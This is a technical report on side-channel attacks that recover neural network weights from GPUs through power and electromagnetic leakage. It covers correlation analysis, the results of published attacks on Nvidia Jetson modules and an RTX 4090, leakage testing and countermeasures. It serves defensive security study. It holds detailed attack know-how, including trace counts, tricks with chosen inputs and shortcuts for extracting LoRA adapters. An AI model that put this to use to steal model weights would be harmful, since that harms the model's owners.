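# Protecting neural network weights from side-channel leakage during GPU inference

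## How correlation attacks read weights, and the ways to resist them

Side-channel leakage is information that escapes from a computing device through its physical behaviour, such as the power it draws, the electromagnetic field around it, or the time it takes. Researchers showed in the 1990s that these signals can reveal the secret keys inside smart cards. They can also reveal a neural network's parameters, the weights and biases it learned in training. Most neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw slightly more or less power depending on the numbers they process, including the parameters.

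Companies treat these parameters as trade secrets, partly because training is expensive. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, put the cost of training the largest language models at more than $100 million. Data centres restrict physical access, but anyone who buys a camera, drone or car can open it and reach the hardware that runs its network. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used an electromagnetic probe to recover weights and biases from two of Nvidia's Jetson modules, small "edge" GPUs for such products. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and pointed users to its guidelines on preventing physical access. The paper called protecting the computation itself "an open problem".

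Most of the candidate countermeasures come from cryptography, where the secret is a key of perhaps 16 bytes and a designer can often accept several times the usual computation to protect it. A neural network may have millions of secret weights, uses most of them for every answer, and may have to answer within milliseconds on little power. A countermeasure therefore has to make the attack much harder without making the device too slow or too large, or causing it to use too much power.

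### The sum that leaks

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a bias, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, write this as y = Activation(∑(weight · x) + bias). Training sets the weights and biases. Inference, the everyday use of the network, applies the same weights and biases to each new input. In a dense layer, every neuron has a weight for every input. In a convolutional layer, a filter, which is a small matrix of weights, slides across an image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. A 3 × 3 filter on a grey-scale image has nine weights.

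A chip cannot add up a long weighted sum in one step. It multiplies one input by one weight, adds the product to a running total, and moves on to the next pair:

s_j = s_(j-1) + w_j x_j

Engineers call this step multiply-accumulate and the running total s_j the partial sum. The partial sum sits in a register, a small row of storage cells next to the arithmetic circuits, and each new partial sum overwrites the previous one.

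Overwriting takes energy, and the amount depends on the data. A bit that keeps its value costs almost nothing. A bit that flips has to charge or discharge a tiny capacitor, and for an instant current also runs straight through the switching gate. In 2004 Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, turned this into a formula for the power W at the moment when a value D replaces a value R:

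W = a · H(D ⊕ R) + b

Here D ⊕ R marks the bits in which the two values differ, and H counts them to give the Hamming distance. The factor a converts flipped bits into power, and b collects everything else, including noise. If the old value R was zero, the distance equals the number of 1 bits in D, called its Hamming weight. Both counts serve as leakage models, which predict the signal from the data. Hamming weight tends to fit a value that travels over a shared bus, while Hamming distance tends to fit a register that changes its contents.

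The same current produces a magnetic field, so a probe close to the chip picks up much the same information as a power meter. Because s_j contains w_j x_j, the number of flipped bits depends on the weight.

### A correlation attack in numbers

One recording of power or field strength during an inference (a trace) reveals very little about a weight, because it also picks up everything else the chip is doing. The attacker therefore collects many traces with different known inputs. For each possible value of the weight, the attacker calculates what the register would have held for each input and how many bits would have been set or flipped. The attacker then compares each guess's list of predictions with the measured signal using Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in perfect proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated, and picks the guess with the highest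 correlation. Cryptographers call the method correlation power analysis (CPA) when the traces record power, and correlation electromagnetic analysis (CEMA) when they record the field.

Suppose the true weight is 3, the register starts at zero, and the attacker feeds in 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7.

| Input | 3 × input (binary) | 1 bits | 5 × input (binary) | 1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 |
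| 2 | 6 (110) | 2 | 10 (1010) | 2 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 |
| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 |

Without noise, the signal follows the pattern 2, 2, 2, 4, 3. A guess of 3 predicts this pattern exactly, so its correlation is 1.00. A guess of 5 predicts 2, 2, 4, 3, 3, and its correlation is about 0.20. The attacker doesn't need to know how many millivolts each flipped bit adds, because correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset.

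Noise lowers the correct guess's correlation. In the model of Brier and colleagues, that correlation is aσ_H / √(a²σ_H² + σ_b²), where σ_H is the spread of the bit counts and σ_b the spread of the noise. If the noise has three times the variance of the data-dependent part, the correct guess reaches only 0.5. A wrong guess could easily beat that by luck with five traces, but almost certainly not with five thousand, because chance correlations shrink as traces accumulate. An attack therefore needs enough traces to distinguish the correct guess, and many countermeasures aim to increase that number.

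The example also has a flaw that real attackers face. The guess 6 predicts 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 as well, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits left and appends a zero. So 3, 6, 12 and 24 are indistinguishable by Hamming weight, as long as the register is wide enough. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey) that several weight candidates can predict the same signal in a convolution and that Hamming distance can give better results.

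The tie breaks once the register already holds a value from an earlier step. If that value is 1, a weight of 3 gives new partial sums of 4, 7, 10, 16 and 22, which flip 2, 2, 3, 2 and 4 bits. A weight of 6 flips 2, 2, 2, 4 and 3. The two lists now correlate at only about 0.06, so a noise-free trace distinguishes the weights. The first weight of a filter may have no earlier sum to break the tie. This fits the remark in *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) that the correlation for the very first weight may not be robust and that attackers do better to guess the first two weights together.

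Once the attacker has recovered the first weights, they can compute the partial sum up to that point for every input, then recover the next weight, and finally the bias. Recovering one weight at a time makes the attack practical, because nine 8-bit weights take nine rounds of 256 guesses instead of the 2^72 combinations needed to guess them jointly.

It also means that a wrong weight early on spoils the predictions for later ones, and wrong weights in one layer spoil the inputs that the attacker calculates for the next. Horváth and colleagues simulated such errors in *SoK* by adding random noise to the parameters of several trained image classifiers. For one of them, MobileNet, the noisy parameters had to correlate with the originals at more than 0.9994 to keep the accuracy above 77.8 per cent. That is stricter than the 99.75 per cent they give as the best extraction accuracy at the time.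 A countermeasure might therefore offer considerable protection by leaving the stolen weights slightly wrong, but that protection would be fragile. An attacker who has some training data can retrain an approximate copy, and *SoK* points out that inexact parameters may still be good enough to craft inputs that fool the original network.

### What a GPU changes

In the example, only one register changed at a time, but on a GPU hundreds may change at once. A GPU runs a function, called a kernel, in many parallel threads, each of which applies the same instructions to its own data. The hardware groups threads into warps of 32, whose threads normally execute each instruction together. Warps run on streaming multiprocessors (SMs), blocks of the chip with their own registers and arithmetic units. Each SM in the Jetson modules has four sub-partitions, each of which can issue an instruction to one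 warp per clock cycle. The older Jetson Nano has one SM with 128 arithmetic cores, and the Jetson Orin Nano has eight SMs with 1,024 cores in total.

The probe picks up the sum of all this activity. Brier and colleagues derived that predicting only l of the m switching bits multiplies the correlation by √(l/m). If an attacker models one thread of a warp, and the other 31 write equally wide registers with unrelated contents, the correlation falls to about 18 per cent of its full value. But the contents are often related, because many threads use the same weight at the same moment on different inputs. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict all of those threads together.

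The attacker also has to align the traces before correlating them, because the multiplication of interest occurs at slightly different points in different traces. The GPU's scheduler does not start a given warp in the same clock cycle at every inference, and the clock itself is unsteady.

GPU instructions also merge several multiplications. For 8-bit integer (INT8) weights, the code that Horvath and colleagues examined in *BarraCUDA* used an instruction that multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds all four products to the register. The intermediate sums never reach the register, so the attacker faces 2^32 combinations instead of 256. Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices in one instruction, can merge even more. One such instruction in *Kraken* multiplies a 16 × 16 matrix of inputs by a 16 × 8 matrix of weights, and a single result can depend on up to 16 weights, or 128 bits.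 An attacker who can choose the inputs can set all but one of them to zero, so that the result depends on only one weight.

### The attacker

Studies of these attacks mostly assume the same adversary, who has the device on a bench and can open it, remove the heat sink and place a probe wherever the signal is best. The adversary knows the network's architecture (the types, sizes and order of its layers) and lacks only the parameters. They also know the inputs, and can choose them where instructions merge several weights. They can run the network as often as they like and have an identical device to practise on. They cannot exploit a software bug to read the memory directly.

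This is a strong adversary, but a plausible one for a product on sale. An attacker may well know the architecture, because manufacturers often use published designs and other side-channel attacks can recover the layer structure. Horváth and colleagues' *SoK* sorts 27 physical attacks on neural networks by whether they targeted the architecture, the parameters or the private inputs. Architecture attacks often need only visual inspection of a few traces and a list of common designs, and five of them worked on GPUs. Eleven attacks targeted parameters. All of them used correlation or a closely related statistical method and required known inputs, and only one ran on a GPU. The others targeted ordinary processors and FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure).

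The survey's standard attacker also faces a device without countermeasures. Méndez Real and Salvador wrote in 2021 that they knew of no attack on a protected network. So the published trace counts mostly come from attacks on unprotected systems, and there is much less evidence about protected ones.

Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish this physical attacker from a remote one, who shares a cloud machine with the victim and uses software to monitor caches or measure delays. Remote attackers cannot place a probe near a register, and stopping them requires different defences.

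### Where each countermeasure acts

The attack works only if the attacker can calculate a value that the chip also computes, that value affects the signal, the signal reaches the probe, and the relevant moment falls at a known place in many traces. Each family of countermeasures interferes with one of these conditions.

Masking removes the value that the attacker could calculate. The chip splits each secret number into random shares, draws new randomness for every inference, and computes on the shares, so that no single register content depends on the secret. An attacker can answer with a higher-order attack, which combines the leakage of several moments where a first-order attack uses one. *Double Strike* (2026) describes masking as the approach that allows provable security, at a cost that rises quadratically. (Higher-order attacks also have a use where there is no masking. *Kraken* combined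 several moments that depend on the same weight simply to get by with fewer traces.)

Shuffling leaves the data unchanged but performs independent multiplications in a new random order at each inference, so the same point in two traces usually corresponds to different weights. Random delays also misalign traces, though signal processing can sometimes realign them.

Constant-time code makes the running time, branches and memory addresses independent of secret data. This closes the timing channel, which matters most against remote attackers. But updating the partial sum still flips the same bits in the register, so that leak remains, and the more regular timing may even make traces easier to align.

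A metal shield weakens the electromagnetic field that reaches the probe, and extra switching activity adds noise that masks the signal. But an attacker with physical access to the device can remove the shield and average many traces of the same input to reduce random noise.

Balanced circuits address leakage at its physical source, the switching of bits. In dual-rail logic, for example, a pair of complementary wires carries each bit, so each operation should switch the same number of wires whatever the data. This requires a different chip, so people who buy off-the-shelf GPUs can't add it.

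A trusted processor can scale, permute or otherwise disguise the weights before the GPU receives them, then correct the GPU's results. Even a perfectly successful correlation attack on the GPU may then recover only the disguised weights. The protection depends on how hard the disguise is to reverse.

Masking is one of two broad strategies in the cryptographic literature. The other, hiding, uses shuffling, delays, noise and balanced circuits to weaken the link between signal and data without changing the data. Brier and colleagues judged in 2004 that no single countermeasure of either kind was absolutely secure, but that combining at least two was "practically dissuasive". They were writing about smart cards, whose secrets are small enough to protect with two countermeasures at once.

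### Measuring resistance

The most direct test is to carry out the attack. After each batch of traces, the evaluator sorts all candidate values by their correlation and records the position of the correct one, called the key rank, a term from cryptography. At rank 0, the correct weight is first in the list and the attack has succeeded. For an 8-bit weight, random guessing would give an average rank of about 127. The usual figure of merit is the number of traces after which the rank falls to 0 and stays there. A rank slightly above 0 does not make the weight safe, since an attacker can often test the top dozen candidates by other means.

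Attacks take time and skill, and a failed attack may only show that the evaluator was not very good at it. Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA) avoids this problem by looking for any dependence of the signal on the data, whether or not anyone knows how to exploit it. The method goes back to a 2011 workshop paper, *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* by Goodwill, Jun and colleagues. The evaluator records two sets of traces, A and B, that differ in one respect. For neural networks a common choice is to keep one weight fixed in set A and draw it at random for every trace in set B. At each point in time the evaluator then computes Welch's t-statistic:

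t = (X_A − X_B) / √(S_A²/N_A + S_B²/N_B)

where X is the average signal in each set, S its standard deviation and N the number of traces. An absolute value above 4.5 counts as leakage. By chance alone this happens at roughly one point in 100,000, which sounds negligible until one considers how long the traces are. Those of one layer in *BarraCUDA* had 400,000 points, enough for a few false alarms in every test. Goodwill and colleagues therefore asked for two independent experiments, and failed a device only if both crossed the threshold at the same point and in the same direction.

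An attacker may be unable to extract the weights even when the t-value is above the threshold of 4.5, and a device can remain unsafe after its t-value falls. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) tested shuffling on the Edge TPU, a small Google chip for neural networks, with 100,000 traces. In one layer, the peak t-value dropped from 312 to 101, which is still more than twenty times the threshold. In the layer before, it fell only from 155 to 152, which the paper attributes to leakage of the inputs. For a constant leak, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so the drop from 312 to 101 means that an evaluator needs about ten times as many traces to reach the same t-value.

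The same square root explains why a pass holds only for the number of traces in the test. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, stress that a statistical test can find evidence of a leak but can never prove that there is none. They give a formula for how many traces a t-test needs to detect a leak of a given size. If a leak shifts the average signal by one hundredth of a standard deviation, the evaluator needs about 1.1 million traces for a four-in-five chance of crossing the threshold at that point. With 100,000 traces the chance is below one per cent, so the device would almost always pass, even though an attacker with a few million traces could still look for the leak.

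ISO/IEC 17825, the international standard that Whitnall and Oswald criticised, applied TVLA to cryptographic devices. Its 2016 edition set the number of traces at 10,000 for one security level and 100,000 for the next. A new edition appeared in January 2024. Some weights in *BarraCUDA* took up to 20 million traces to recover, so a GPU could in principle pass a test of the 2016 size and still leak its weights.

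Goodwill and colleagues recommended testing with as many traces as an attacker could reasonably collect or, if the device limits how often it uses one key, testing up to that limit. A smart card can change its key after a set number of uses, but a neural network keeps the same weights until someone retrains it. A camera that analyses 30 frames a second runs 20 million inferences in under eight days.

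## Attacks measured on unprotected GPUs

To judge a countermeasure, an evaluator needs to know how many traces the attack takes without it. The published figures for weights on GPUs come from one group, centred on Radboud University in the Netherlands, that worked mostly on Nvidia's Jetson modules. The group first targeted the architecture, which is much easier to recover than the weights.

In *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021) recorded the electromagnetic field of a Jetson Nano while it ran small networks. They could identify the number of layers, the number of neurons and the type of activation function from about a dozen traces, whatever the inputs were. They left recovering the weights to future work.

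Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, automated architecture extraction for networks that companies deploy. They ran 15 well-known image classifiers, with 2.5 million to 43 million parameters each, on the Jetson Nano and trained a small neural network to identify them from their traces. It classified 99 per cent of 900 test traces correctly, using a single trace each time. The attacker must know beforehand that the device runs one of the 15, and the researchers had slowed the GPU to 76 MHz, less than a tenth of its top speed.

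Each test network had new random weights, but these hardly changed the overall trace, so the architecture is easy to recognise and the weights are hard to recover. The architecture determines when the chip is busy and for how long, while a weight only affects how many bits flip in a register.

### Weights from two Jetson modules

Horvath and colleagues presented *BarraCUDA*, the first known recovery of weights from a GPU through its physical emissions, at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They attacked the optimized GPU code that Nvidia's TensorRT software generates from a trained network. Nvidia doesn't publish the source of this code, so the researchers disassembled it to find out which partial sums it writes to the registers. The network was EfficientNetB0, an image classifier with 5.3 million parameters, which they filled with random weights. The weights were 16-bit floating-point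 numbers (FP16) on the Jetson Nano and 8-bit integers (INT8) on the newer Jetson Orin Nano.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | FP16 | INT8 |
| GPU clock | 920 MHz | 625 MHz |
| Candidates per weight | about 35,000 | 256 |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
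| Time to align traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

On the Jetson Nano, one instruction multiplies two pairs of FP16 numbers but keeps the two results in separate halves of a register. Each partial sum therefore takes in one new weight at a time, and the attackers could use random inputs as long as they knew them. They tried only weights between −5 and 5, because most weights in trained image classifiers are in that range.

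The ten days of recording are needed only once, because the same traces contain the leakage of every weight. Horvath and colleagues expect deeper FP16 layers to need no more traces. The computing time grows with the number of parameters. At six minutes each, 9,564 parameters take about 40 days on one graphics card, although an attacker can divide the work among many cards. The 20 million traces are an upper bound, since one bias reached rank 0 after 5 million. Mohammadi and colleagues give the number of traces recorded in the ten days as about 15 million.

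The attack took millions of traces because the leak is faint. In a talk in May 2024, Horvath and colleagues showed that predictions for the correct weight had a correlation of only about 0.01 to 0.02 with the signal measured on the Jetson Nano. By the formula of Brier and colleagues, a correlation of 0.01 means that the noise has about 10,000 times the variance of the part of the signal the attacker can predict. With 7 million traces, chance correlations are around 0.0004, so 0.01 is clearly above chance. Telling the correct weight from its neighbours is probably harder, because nearly equal FP16 weights produce nearly equal partial sums, so both predictions fit the signal.

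On the Orin Nano, the correct INT8 weight reached rank 0 after 300,000 traces on average. Developers choose INT8 to save time and memory, but it leaves only 256 candidates for each weight, which surely makes the weight easier to guess. The two modules also differ in chip design, clock speed and code, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction in traces comes from the number format.

Processing more inputs in parallel protected the weights only slightly. When the Orin Nano processed a batch of 16 inputs at once, the first layer ran with 7,232 threads instead of 512, yet 500,000 traces were still enough for the attack. According to the paper, the chip can execute only a limited number of threads at once and the rest have to wait, so a larger batch mainly makes the inference longer. This slowed the experiment, and collecting and aligning the traces took five days.

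The researchers also attacked a dense layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons, or about 400,000 weights. All the neurons receive the same inputs, so the attacker can use the same traces for all of them, and 300,000 traces were again enough on average. Attacking a larger layer therefore takes more computation without requiring additional traces.

On both modules, the probe picked up the weights from capacitors on the circuit board beside the chip. Covering only the chip would not stop this leak.

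### Predicting a whole warp

*BarraCUDA* predicted the register of a single thread and treated everything else as noise. In March 2026 Horvath and colleagues showed in *Kraken* that an attacker can predict much more of the signal. They again used the Orin Nano, this time at 920 MHz with Tensor Core kernels, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network.

A Tensor Core instruction in that layer applies each weight to 16 different inputs. The threads of the warp then write 16 new partial sums to their registers at almost the same time. The attacker knows the inputs, so for each guess of the weight they can predict how many bits flip in every one of these registers, and add up the results:

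P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

Here s₁ is the old partial sum for the first input, s₁′ is the new one, and HD is the Hamming distance between them. Suppose three registers all hold the value 1 and the inputs are 1, 2 and 3. A weight of 3 flips 2, 2 and 3 bits, or 7 in total, while a weight of 6 flips 2 bits in each register, or 6 in total. The attacker correlates these totals with the traces in the usual way. Other registers that change at that moment still add noise, but 16 registers now contribute to the signal.

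*Kraken* does not make clear how many traces it saves by predicting the whole warp. It gives an average of 300,000 traces and, in the next sentence, an average of 100,000. The 300,000 figure is also the INT8 average in *BarraCUDA*, so it may have been meant as a comparison. If it describes the new attack, predicting the whole warp did not reduce the number of traces, although the GPU ran faster and the Tensor Core kernel did more work in parallel. If 100,000 is right, the new attack needs a third as many traces as the INT8 attack in *BarraCUDA*. *Kraken* also contrasts its result with "millions" of traces in *BarraCUDA*, but that fits only the FP16 attack on the Jetson Nano.

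Combining several moments in the same trace produced a larger reduction in the number of traces needed. The GPU uses each weight of a filter many times during an inference, and each use leaks information about the weight. To combine two moments with signals t₁ and t₂, the researchers added the two predictions and correlated the result with (t₁ + t₂)². With three moments, one weight reached rank 0 after about 10,000 traces.

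That result is for a single weight. The paper adds that probe position still matters most, and that only some of the useful moments leak at any one position. Not every streaming multiprocessor leaked every weight, but together they leaked all of them.

Even so, a countermeasure has to allow for an attack this efficient. *BarraCUDA* reports collecting up to two million traces a day on the Jetson Nano, and at that rate 10,000 traces take about seven minutes. A countermeasure that multiplied the number of traces needed by 100 would increase the collection time to half a day, and a factor of 1,000 would increase it to five days.

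### A metre away, through glass

Horvath and colleagues also tried to recover weights from a distance, in the far field, where the signal travels as a radio wave. They targeted an Nvidia RTX 4090 desktop GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model whose weights Meta has published. The GPU's 2,565 MHz clock signal acts like the carrier wave of an AM radio station. Data on the chip slightly changes the wave's strength, and a receiver tuned to the clock frequency can pick up these changes.

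The researchers placed an antenna one metre from the GPU, with glass in between. They recorded 4,000 different inputs 500 times each, 2 million traces in all, and averaged the repetitions to reduce noise. They looked for one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. Among 5,106 candidates, the correct values ranked 0, 4 and 11. Random guessing would give an average rank of about 2,550, so the weights affected the signal even at that distance.

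This is still far from stealing a model. Each register value on this GPU depends on eight weights, and the researchers assumed the attacker already knew all but the one being recovered. They call the attack a proof of concept and say exploiting the leak is not yet practical. Distance and glass also weakened the signal. At 25 centimetres without glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million at one metre. Keeping probes off the chip may still not be enough protection, because the researchers measured the leak without opening the computer or touching the board.

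### What still limits the attackers

None of these experiments recovered a whole network. In the deeper layers of an INT8 network, each instruction combines four weights, so an attacker has 2^32 combinations to try. Each group of four would take one GPU about 500 days at the speed of the FP16 attack, assuming the time grows in proportion to the number of guesses.

*BarraCUDA* avoided this on the dense layer, and *Kraken* on the 288 weights, by setting three of the four inputs to zero. But an attacker can directly choose only the first layer's inputs, since each later layer receives the previous layer's output.

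Horvath and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so zeros are common inside the network. An attacker could record traces for random inputs and keep only those in which the right three values are zero. If each value were zero half the time, independently of the others, one trace in eight would qualify, and 300,000 usable traces would require 2.4 million recordings. The attacker could also solve a system of equations to find first-layer inputs that produce zeros in the right places in later layers. The paper leaves open whether this would work in practice.

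The INT8 kernels store biases as 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), again with 2^32 possible values, and the researchers recovered none of them. Without a layer's biases, an attacker can't calculate the exact inputs to the next layer.

A large search space may be weak protection, however. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of an FP32 weight from a microcontroller after testing only about 64,000 candidates. Floating-point numbers that are close in value usually share their leading bits, so the researchers started with 40,001 evenly spaced values and used only the leading bits to predict the signal. They then searched more finely around the best matches, predicting all 32 bits only in the last round. The attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 171 traces.

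The microcontroller was a much easier target than a GPU. It ran at 7.37 MHz without parallel threads, the attackers practised on the same board they later attacked, and they recovered a single weight in the first layer. The search might fail in the noise of a GPU, but it exploits the number format, which is the same on both chips. On the Jetson Nano, the FP16 bias also leaked much more clearly than the weights. FP32 biases may therefore be vulnerable even though there are too many values to try one by one.

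Language models are harder to attack with chosen inputs because they first replace each token (a word or part of a word) with an embedding, a list of numbers fixed in training. An attacker can choose only the tokens, so they can't set all but one of those numbers to zero.

*Kraken* considers what an attacker could do if it were possible to vary one input and hold the other seven constant. The register would then contain

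s = w·x + c

where w is the unknown weight, x the known input and c the unknown but constant sum of the other seven products. The attacker would have to guess c, which has 32 bits, together with w, which has about 12 bits of uncertainty. That makes at most 2^44 combinations for each weight, or about 18 trillion. The paper considers this feasible for an adversary with enough computing power and a small number of weights to recover. With fixed embeddings, though, a different word changes all eight inputs at once. The attacker would probably have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, and the researchers don't know exactly how the hardware adds those up.

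The last obstacle is the number of weights. In their 2024 talk, Horvath and colleagues estimated that the computing for a network with 5 million weights would cost $50,000 to $60,000, at five minutes per weight. That is about 48 years on a single graphics card rented at around 13 cents an hour. At the same rate, a model with a billion weights would cost $10 million to $12 million, even if every weight were as easy to recover as those in the first layers. *BarraCUDA* says that a full extraction was beyond the researchers' own computing resources, but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

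### Fine-tuned models have fewer secrets

An attacker may not need all the weights. Many developers start with an open language model, whose weights anyone can download, and adapt it to their own purpose. A popular method called Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, known as an adapter:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, with about 4.2 million weights. If B is 2,048 × 8 and A is 8 × 2,048, the adapter contains 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many, and only these are secret. At five minutes per number, one graphics card would need about 114 days to recover them, compared with 40 years for all of W.

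Some developers add BA to W before they install the model, so the device stores only W′. All 4.2 million weights then differ from the public ones, but an attacker doesn't have to recover them all. Subtracting the matching public weight from a recovered weight gives one entry of BA, and eight rows and eight columns of BA are usually enough to calculate the rest, apart from rounding errors.

Horvath and colleagues use LoRA to argue that attacks on large models could be worthwhile, but they did not extract an adapter. Their far-field test targeted matrices of the original Llama model, and the problem of fixed embeddings remains. Having few secret weights to protect can also help a defender. If the device keeps the adapter separate, a high-overhead countermeasure such as masking might need to cover only the calculations that involve A and B.

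### Approximate copies and other secrets

Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, doubts that side channels will ever reveal all the weights of a very large model. In an April 2026 post on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of the ACM's computer architecture group (SIGARCH), he wrote that no existing side channel can do so "scalably and predictably". His view is consistent with the Jetson experiments, which the post cites as successful attacks on simple networks.

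Rakin expects attackers to aim instead for a copy that behaves like the original. They could use side channels to learn general facts about the weights, such as their signs, how many are zero and how many bits each one has, and then train a copy that fits those facts. This requires some training data, which an attacker may not have. If Rakin is right, a countermeasure could prevent the recovery of exact weights and still leak enough to help an attacker train a copy. Key rank wouldn't reveal this leakage, because a weight at rank 50 looks safe by that measure even if the attacker already knows its sign and approximate size.

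A device can also leak information about users' prompts and the model's output. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, while its main processor ran Llama 3.2 1B. They trained a classifier on traces of 50 medical and other sensitive words, and it was 97.2 per cent accurate at identifying which of these words the model was producing. Another version of the attack could rank all of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. For words that had not appeared in its training, it placed the correct token among the first 100 in 67 per cent of cases. The researchers also reconstructed the general meaning of users' prompts. The experiment used a CPU, so it doesn't show how easily a GPU would leak the same information. But the model's weights were already public, and a countermeasure that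 only disguises weights would not have protected these users.

*BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* both recommend masking or shuffling to protect the weights, but neither tests them. Horvath and colleagues warn in *BarraCUDA* that masking would slow execution, which might rule it out for real-time systems, and also propose loading the bias into the register before the first weight. The 2024 talk suggests a GPU-specific form of shuffling, in which the hardware would run the warps in random order. None of this work gives a trace count for a protected GPU kernel, so evidence on how well these methods resist attack has to come from theory and other kinds of chip.

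## Whether parallel computation protects the weights by itself

A GPU changes hundreds of registers at once, while a correlation attack looks for the effect of one or a few of them. *BarraCUDA*, by Horvath and colleagues, lists this parallelism as one reason attacks on GPUs are difficult. The paper's attack shows that extracting weights is still possible, but parallelism might make it take too much effort to be practical. A defender would get this protection without extra work, since every GPU already computes in parallel.

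Little research has examined whether parallel computation protects the weights by itself. Potluri and Koushanfar, in *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, found that 64 per cent of published attacks and defences concerned hardware that computes sequentially, although most commercial accelerators compute in parallel.

### How parallelism dilutes the signal

Suppose N registers change at the same moment. Each adds an amount P to the signal. These amounts all have the same variance v and are unrelated to one another, so the total signal has variance Nv. An attacker predicts only the first register's amount, P₁. The covariance of P₁ with the total is v, because the other registers have nothing to do with it. The correlation is therefore

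ρ = v / (√v · √(Nv)) = 1/√N

If an attacker predicts the value of one of N registers, the correlation with the measured leakage is at most 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 registers. This applies to whole registers the rule that Brier and colleagues derived for bits. Chance correlations shrink with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker with half the correlation needs about four times the traces. The number of traces needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to N.

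Now suppose that n of the N registers depend on the same weight, each with a different known input. The attacker can predict all n and add up the predictions. The sum has variance nv, and its covariance with the total signal is also nv:

ρ = nv / (√(nv) · √(Nv)) = √(n/N)

With N = 128 and n = 16, the correlation rises from 0.09 to 0.35, and the attacker needs about a sixteenth as many traces. *Kraken* measured at most a threefold reduction in traces, though the comparison was not made under equal conditions.

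Real traces contain other noise. If its variance is σ², the correlation becomes √(nv / (Nv + σ²)). Predicting 16 registers still reduces the number of traces needed by the same factor of 16, but N hardly matters if σ² is much larger than Nv. This may well be true of the Jetson Nano, where the correct weight's correlation was only about 0.01. It would take 10,000 unrelated registers to dilute the signal that much, but the chip has only 128 arithmetic cores. Even if the measurement blends ten clock cycles, most of the noise probably comes from elsewhere, so doubling the number of cores would make little difference to the attacker.

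N also includes only registers that switch simultaneously. The larger batch on the Orin Nano therefore hardly protected the weights, since most of the extra threads were waiting to run.

### When every multiplier receives the same input

The derivation assumes that the registers' contents are unrelated. In a dense layer they aren't, because every neuron multiplies the same input by its own weight. Brosch, Probst and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich studied this case in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026).

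They simulated an array of processing elements, each consisting of a multiplier, an adder and a 32-bit register. Each element computes one neuron. At every step, all the elements receive the same 8-bit input and multiply it by different 8-bit weights. The simulated power was simply the number of bits that flipped in all the registers, without any noise. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations with random weights and inputs, and fitted a curve to the correlation of the correct guess:

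ρ(N) = a · e^(−bN) + c

For the first multiplication, a = 0.369, b = 0.637 and c = 0.534. For the eighth partial sum, the values are 0.482, 0.507 and 0.393. The formula is a fit, not a derivation, and it works badly for a single element, where it gives about 0.7 and the simulated correlation is exactly 1. For larger arrays it gives the following values:

| Elements in parallel | Unrelated registers (1/√N) | Shared input, first product | Shared input, eighth sum |
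|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

With a shared input, the correlation soon stops falling. All the registers respond to the same number, so they tend to flip many bits or few bits together. If every pair of registers has a correlation of r, the correct guess's correlation with the total approaches √r instead of zero as the number of registers grows.

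A correlation of 0.39 is about 40 times the Jetson Nano's, but an attacker may still pick the wrong weight, because wrong guesses also correlate with the total, and some correlate more strongly than the correct one. This happens in the small example from the start of the report. With the inputs 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, a weight of 3 produces 2, 2, 2, 4 and 3 one-bits, and a weight of 5 produces 2, 2, 4, 3 and 3. If two elements compute both products at once, the signal is 4, 4, 6, 7, 6. The correct guesses 3 and 5 correlate with it at 0.79 and 0.76. The guess 25, which is wrong for both elements, predicts 3, 3, 4, 6, 6 and correlates at 0.88. Recording the same five inputs more times would not change that order.

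With a full range of inputs, misleading the attacker takes more than two elements. In the simulations, wrong guesses overtook the correct one at about ten elements for the first product and about 15 for later sums. Beyond that point, extra traces don't help because the wrong guess's lead isn't due to chance. Brosch and colleagues contrast this with parallel elements that process unrelated inputs, where more traces can make up for the lower correlation.

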